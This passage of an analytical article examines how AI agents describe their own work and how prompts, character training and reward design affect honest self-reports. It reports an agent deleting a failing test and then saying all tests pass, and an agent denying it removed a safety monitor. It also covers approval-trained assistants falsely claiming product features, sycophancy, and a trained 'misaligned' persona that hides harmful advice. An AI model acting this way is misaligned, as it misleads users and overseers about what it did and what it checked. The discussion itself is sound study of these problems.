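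"Tool" describes the agent poorly, because she never asked it to delete the test and didn't know that it had. "Collaborator" captures the agent's initiative but overstates its stake in the outcome, since it won't have to deal with an angry customer. The most accurate of the usual descriptions may be "agent", which the October 2025 Model Spec mentions as a name for more autonomous systems, or OpenAI's comparison with a consultant who has an agreed scope of work. Under that comparison, the agent exceeded its scope by deleting the test.

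The label that produces the best reliance may not be the most accurate one. "Tool" is less accurate than "collaborator", but it might lead a user to check the model's work more carefully. Or it might lead her to take "all tests pass" at face value. She may prefer "collaborator" simply because she enjoys working with a model that writes "we".

A rough calculation suggests that the choice of label can matter less than telling her which files to check. Suppose two of the 40 files each contain a serious error, she would spot the error in any file she read, and each file takes three minutes. If she reads ten files at random in half an hour, she finds an average of 0.5 errors. If a well-chosen label made her feel responsible enough to read for a full hour, she would find an average of 1. Now suppose the agent lists the ten files where it went beyond her request or was unsure, and each file with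 an error has an 80% chance of being on the list. She would find an average of 1.6 errors in half an hour. Reading the listed files finds more errors than half an hour of random reading if that chance is above 25%, and more than a full hour of it if the chance is above 50%.

No experiment has shown a label to have an effect nearly as large as doubling someone's effort. The list depends on the agent being honest and reasonably self-aware, and the agent that denied removing a safety monitor would have produced a bad list.

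Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for something like this list. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is, and to pause before destructive steps where it can. Because waiting for a person can badly delay long tasks, Anthropic also suggests leaving questions for the person or keeping choices clear and reversible. OpenAI wants models to disclose irreversible actions and keep disruption small. In October it moved the principle on side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override, which Mowshowitz regrets, though it may make little practical difference. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the updated Model Spec also defines honesty as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

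OpenAI's rules also imply an order among the standards. Tone is a weak default that a user can change just by writing in a certain way, while truthfulness is a stronger default that only an explicit instruction can override. So the agent can use the friendly "we" if the developer likes it, but that preference doesn't justify leaving out that it deleted a test. When several descriptions are true, the agent can choose the one that best helps her rely on it appropriately. "All tests pass" and "I deleted the refund test because it kept failing, and you should look at that first" are both true, but only the second would send her to the right file.

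## How a model can be trained to describe itself

A developer who wants an agent to report "I deleted the refund test" has to train the model to describe itself in a certain way and ensure that the description is true. Published training methods do the first well. They can make a small model consistently humorous, loving or even malicious, but most don't include a check of whether the model's description of itself matches its behaviour.

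### Instructions in a system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The developer writes them, tries them on typical requests and revises them, all without changing the model.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Miller (2026) tested a prompt that makes a coding assistant sound like software rather than a colleague. The prompt describes the model as a "stateless text-processing function" and gives it seven rules. Miller gave Claude Sonnet 4 thirty programming tasks, each 13 times with the prompt and 13 times with no system prompt. Every task included a short follow-up from the user, such as "Good." A program then searched the 780 conversations for anthropomorphic markers, meaning words and phrases that suggest a human speaker.

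| Rule | Markers without the prompt | Markers with it |
|---|---|---|
| No first person ("Reading the file", not "Let me read the file") | 735 | 1 |
| No emotion (no "unfortunately") | 119 | 0 |
| No vague hedging ("Unverified", not "It seems like it might be") | 116 | 23 |
| No preferences (trade-offs instead of "It would be better to") | 3 | 1 |
| No shared past (no "As mentioned earlier") | 4 | 6 |
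| No conversational framing (no "So the issue is") | 178 | 2 |
| No greetings or pleasantries | 78 | 0 |
| Total | 1,233 | 33 |

The average conversation also shrank from 528 words to 267, but that explains only a little of the drop in markers, from about 6 per 1,000 words to 0.3.

These counts show that the model obeyed the prompt. Miller did not measure the quality of the output or how much users checked it, and either could have declined. Some of the missing words may have been explanations or warnings.

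The rule on hedging is the riskiest. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person expressions of doubt led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but Miller's prompt bans them. The model can still warn the user by writing "unverified" instead, but the counts don't show how often it did this and how often it dropped the doubt. The rule against "I" may have no effect on users, since the pronoun had no consistent effect in earlier experiments.

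The prompt's description of the model isn't quite true either. According to that description, nothing exists beyond the text the model is currently processing. Miller concedes that this is a simplification, because the model also contains what it learned in training.

Prompts typically fail when the conversation conflicts with them. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to give three small models various personas, then told them, for example, to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. The models often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant.

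### Fine-tuning on written answers

A developer can write good answers to questions such as "What are you?" and "Can I rely on this?", collect many phrasings of each question, and fine-tune the model to give those answers. The model can then describe itself this way without instructions in the prompt.

Maiya and colleagues had the models write the answers themselves. The models already had some training in their personas, by a method described below. Each model answered ten requests to reflect on itself, 1,000 times per request. One request asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography. Each model also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its 12,000 texts.

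In a test of the result, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model was then asked to "tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the persona from the second answer. With the extra training on self-descriptions, the classifier's F1 score, the measure the ALEX-3 experiment used for error detection, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. The extra training therefore made the models stay in character more reliably.

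Some of the self-descriptions that went into the training data were false. One Llama model with a relaxed persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", which it had made up. It also wrote that some people found it a refreshing change from other assistants, although it had no users yet.

Hand-written answers avoid such inventions but have a similar weakness. If every example answer to "Can I rely on this?" includes "I've compared the figures with your document", the model learns to include that sentence without learning to compare the figures.

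### Preference training against a written character

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of responses, one of which is marked as better. For their personas, Maiya and colleagues first wrote roughly ten first-person statements, for example that the assistant is comfortable joking about its imperfections. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received these statements and answered a set of prompts in character. The smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without the statements. Training then made the smaller model more likely to respond like the larger one and less likely to respond as it originally had. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and receives a score for each, can serve the same purpose.

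Anthropic and OpenAI also train models to match written descriptions of character, though neither has published the full method. The open version lets outsiders test what such training does. Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then had a judge identify which one it had chosen. They used this test instead of asking the models about their traits because self-reports are unreliable. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three were trained on the same "loving" character.

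This is a large change, but no people rated the responses. GLM 4.5 Air rated them, and it had also supplied the examples, so its ratings may have favoured its own version of each trait. The researchers acknowledge this risk. All three models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The method works for any character. It produced a "misaligned" assistant that hid harmful advice behind a helpful manner, and a sycophantic one that praised its users and always agreed with them. If a company writes "I am careful and honest" in its document, the training will make the model sound careful and honest, but that doesn't show that the model will catch the wrong notice period.

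### Documents about the model

In the deepest method, the developer writes or generates many texts about the model, such as articles, manuals and question-and-answer pages, and trains the model on them as it would on any other text. The model may then use this information in situations that no example answer covered.

The evidence for this method is less direct. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which training an assistant on synthetic documents changed the beliefs it appeared to hold. Those documents implied that AI assistants held certain beliefs. In their own study, the model's self-written biographies applied a similar idea, although they took the form of conversations.

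Documents are a poor basis for training a model to describe itself when they describe what the developer hopes for or are out of date. Suppose a manual from March lists reading scanned pages as something the assistant cannot do, and an update in June adds that ability. Until someone retrains it, the assistant may keep warning users about a limit it no longer has. A new weakness would be worse, because no document would mention it. Training can also make accurate documents out of date by changing the behaviour they describe, as happened when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own records.

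### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to change its manner can also change its answers, as the 2025 study of warm models found. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published that study in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They compared 50 of the rewritten responses with the originals, then fine-tuned the five models on the whole set in two passes.

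The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, or about 60% more errors than the models originally made. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which probably describe particular models and conditions. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but the average increase was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

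For the published version, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations, as they had done with two other models. GPT-4o stayed close to its original accuracy, which again suggests that training on these conversations did not by itself cause the problem. They concede that the warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth.

A replication from October 2026, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disputes the explanation. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They also trained one copy of each model on the original, unrewritten ChatGPT responses, a control that the *Nature* study lacked. The table shows the average change in accuracy across three models on the question sets that both studies used, calculated from the published scores.

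| Question set | Trained on original responses | Trained on warm responses |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical exam | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Warm responses did about as much harm as the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

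Both findings may be correct for the models tested. Shi and colleagues trained only models of about eight billion parameters, and small models seem to lose knowledge more easily in fine-tuning. In the *Nature* study too, only the smallest model's score on a general knowledge test fell. The cold control used larger models and about a tenth as much data. The original ChatGPT responses may also have been worse than the newer models' own, in which case imitating them in any tone would make a model worse.

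The replication is also a weak test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The three models it tested resisted the user's view only 4 to 6% of the time before any training, so warmth could not make them much worse.

A further experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warm training can still reduce honesty. It used 4,803 training examples that matched the tests better. One version was warm throughout, and the other adapted its tone to the task, with direct answers for maths and firm ones where a user was wrong. Most scores changed little this time. But on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the adaptive tone, the changes were −8, +20 and −6. The test has only 125 questions, and the experiment had no version with a neutral tone.

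The character training study's results are consistent with the replication. Qwen's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training on the "loving" character, and almost as far, to 47.9%, after training on the "flourishing" character, which is supposed to tell people hard truths. Gemma's score rose slightly with both. Maiya and colleagues report that only the misaligned character noticeably reduced ability, but that claim overlooks Qwen's losses on this test.

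Prompts can have side effects too. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional matters avoided the loss. With Llama, the prompt for constant warmth raised the maths score from 39% to 65% but halved the medical reasoning score, so a developer can't assume that a result from one model or task applies to another. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output, although the *Nature* study found no such change in its own safety test.

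A developer who changes an assistant's voice should test its accuracy again, including on questions where the user is sad or mistaken, and compare the results with those of a copy trained on the same material in a neutral tone.

### What the training rewards

Preference and reinforcement training need a measure of a good response, and user approval is the easiest to collect. Suppose a business owner asks an assistant to review a supplier contract. The owner will probably be more pleased with an assistant that says "I've gone through everything carefully" than with one that admits it skipped a schedule. If the owner rates the response straight away, the rating can't reflect an error that comes to light only when the supplier cancels.

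Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* how this can go wrong. They trained a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, who asked for advice, bought one product or nothing, and then compared two assistants' service. The researchers also scored the customer's actual gain: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

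As training on immediate ratings progressed, customers' satisfaction rose while the real benefit to them fell, eventually below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example with three televisions, the trained assistant claimed that two had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but none did.

The researchers then changed only the timing of the rating, so that the customer judged the service after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Satisfaction and real benefit now rose together. Liang and colleagues report that the second assistant also served people better in an online study. The experiment concerned claims about products, but the same incentive should apply to "I've checked this", which pleases users at once and may disappoint them later.

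Training a model on users' approval may also make it less likely to express uncertainty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people relied on the AI too much less often when it said "I'm not sure", but they were also less willing to keep using it.

An alternative is to reward what the user ends up deciding, minus the effort it took:

reward = value of the user's final decision − cost of the time spent checking

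The contract example shows why the second term matters. As before, a serious error wastes ten hours, and a full comparison with the contract takes five minutes and finds nine in ten errors. Suppose the assistant could instead name one clause that takes a minute to check, and that 70% of serious errors are in the named clause. The table gives the average minutes lost per summary to errors and checking combined.

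| What the description leads the owner to do | Serious error in 1 summary in 20 | Serious error in 1 summary in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the summary unchecked | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| Compare the whole summary with the contract | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Check only the clause the assistant names | 12.1 | 3.2 |

The less reliable assistant describes itself best by telling the owner to compare everything, and the more reliable one by naming a clause to check. Training only for final accuracy would lead both to recommend the full comparison, and training for approval might well lead them to give whatever description let the owner skip checking.

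Pres and colleagues propose adding another term, which rewards a model when its self-description matches its behaviour. For "I'm 70% sure", the developer would have the model answer the same question many times and score the stated figure by how close it is to the share of correct answers. This addresses truth directly, but a model could earn the reward with bland descriptions such as "I may be mistaken about any part of this", which is consistent with almost any record. They therefore want developers to combine the term with rewards for helpful and specific answers.

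### Training on readers' decisions

Two methods from 2024 already reward a model for its effect on a reader. The first is *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). A model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, acting as a listener, accepted or rejected each one. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response, so the listener had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. They then trained the first model to prefer right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, treating a wrong answer that the listener accepted as the worst outcome.

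They also tested the method on five people, who saw answers to about 80 questions that they couldn't answer themselves. As defined earlier, *a* is the share of right answers that people accept, and *b* is the share of wrong answers they accept.

| People's decisions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (a) | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

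The model was right about as often as before, but people became much better at telling when it was right. Few of the role labels, voices and warnings in earlier experiments had a comparable effect. Part of the gain probably came from the model admitting ignorance, since people don't accept "I don't know" as an answer. In a larger automated test, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from under 1% to 25%.

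Only five people took part, and they couldn't look anything up. The training also had an odd effect on the model's tone. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might not want a teammate that answers this way.

The second method works on whole paragraphs, so it is more relevant to summaries. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) first had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model then merged them into one paragraph that expressed confidence in claims based on how many versions agreed. If nine versions in ten gave the same answer, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in it. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs.

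The next stage was reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the true notice period is 90 days, a paragraph that leads the reader to give that answer a 90% probability gets a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.1, while one that leads the reader to give it 10% gets about −2.3. Because this reward heavily penalizes confident errors, the best strategy is to convey exactly as much confidence as the evidence justifies.

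When people read the resulting paragraphs, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did with a model trained only to be factual, and they were right at least as often. The improvement carried over to biographies, which the training had not included. But the model also made vague claims more often, and those are easier to get right. For example, a contract summary could accurately describe the notice period as "reasonable" without telling the reader how long it is.

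Neither reward accounts for the reader's time. In both studies, the reader had to decide from the text alone, so writing "see clause 9" would not raise a model's reward. To teach a model to write such pointers, training would need to let the simulated reader open the contract, and lower the reward when it does.

### Three answers about a contract summary

Suppose the owner asks, "Can I rely on this contract summary?" An assistant that gives only a role label might reply:

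> "I'm your contract collaborator, and I'm here to help you get this right."

With a generic warning, the reply would be:

> "AI summaries can contain errors. Please check important information."

A specific reply would state what the assistant did and did not check:

> "I compared the supplier's name and the prices with the contract, and they match. The contract refers to a Schedule B that isn't in your file, so the summary leaves it out. I didn't compare the notice period, but I'm about 70% sure it's 30 days. I'd check clause 9 before relying on that."

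The table marks which parts the model could know to be true.

| Statement | Could the model know it? |
|---|---|
| "I'm your contract collaborator" | It could know that its maker uses the word, but not that it shares responsibility as a human collaborator would |
| "AI summaries can contain errors" | Yes, from its training, but this is true of every summary |
| "I compared the supplier's name and the prices" | Only if the comparison took place as a separate step and the model can see a record of it |
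| "They match" | Yes, if a program compared the exact text; less certainly if the model judged it |
| "I didn't compare the notice period" | Yes, from the same record |
| "Schedule B isn't in your file" | Yes, if it has the whole file and can search it |
| "I'm about 70% sure" | Only if someone has tested its stated confidence on similar contracts |
| "Look at clause 9" | Yes, it can find the clause that deals with notice |

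The specific answer directs the owner to the right page, but it also contains the most statements that could be false. Whether two of the most persuasive ones, the comparison and the 70%, are true depends on facts outside the answer. A developer can make the statement about the comparison true by having the product run the comparison and give the model the log. Fine-tuning on answers like this without that step would teach the model to report checks that never happened.
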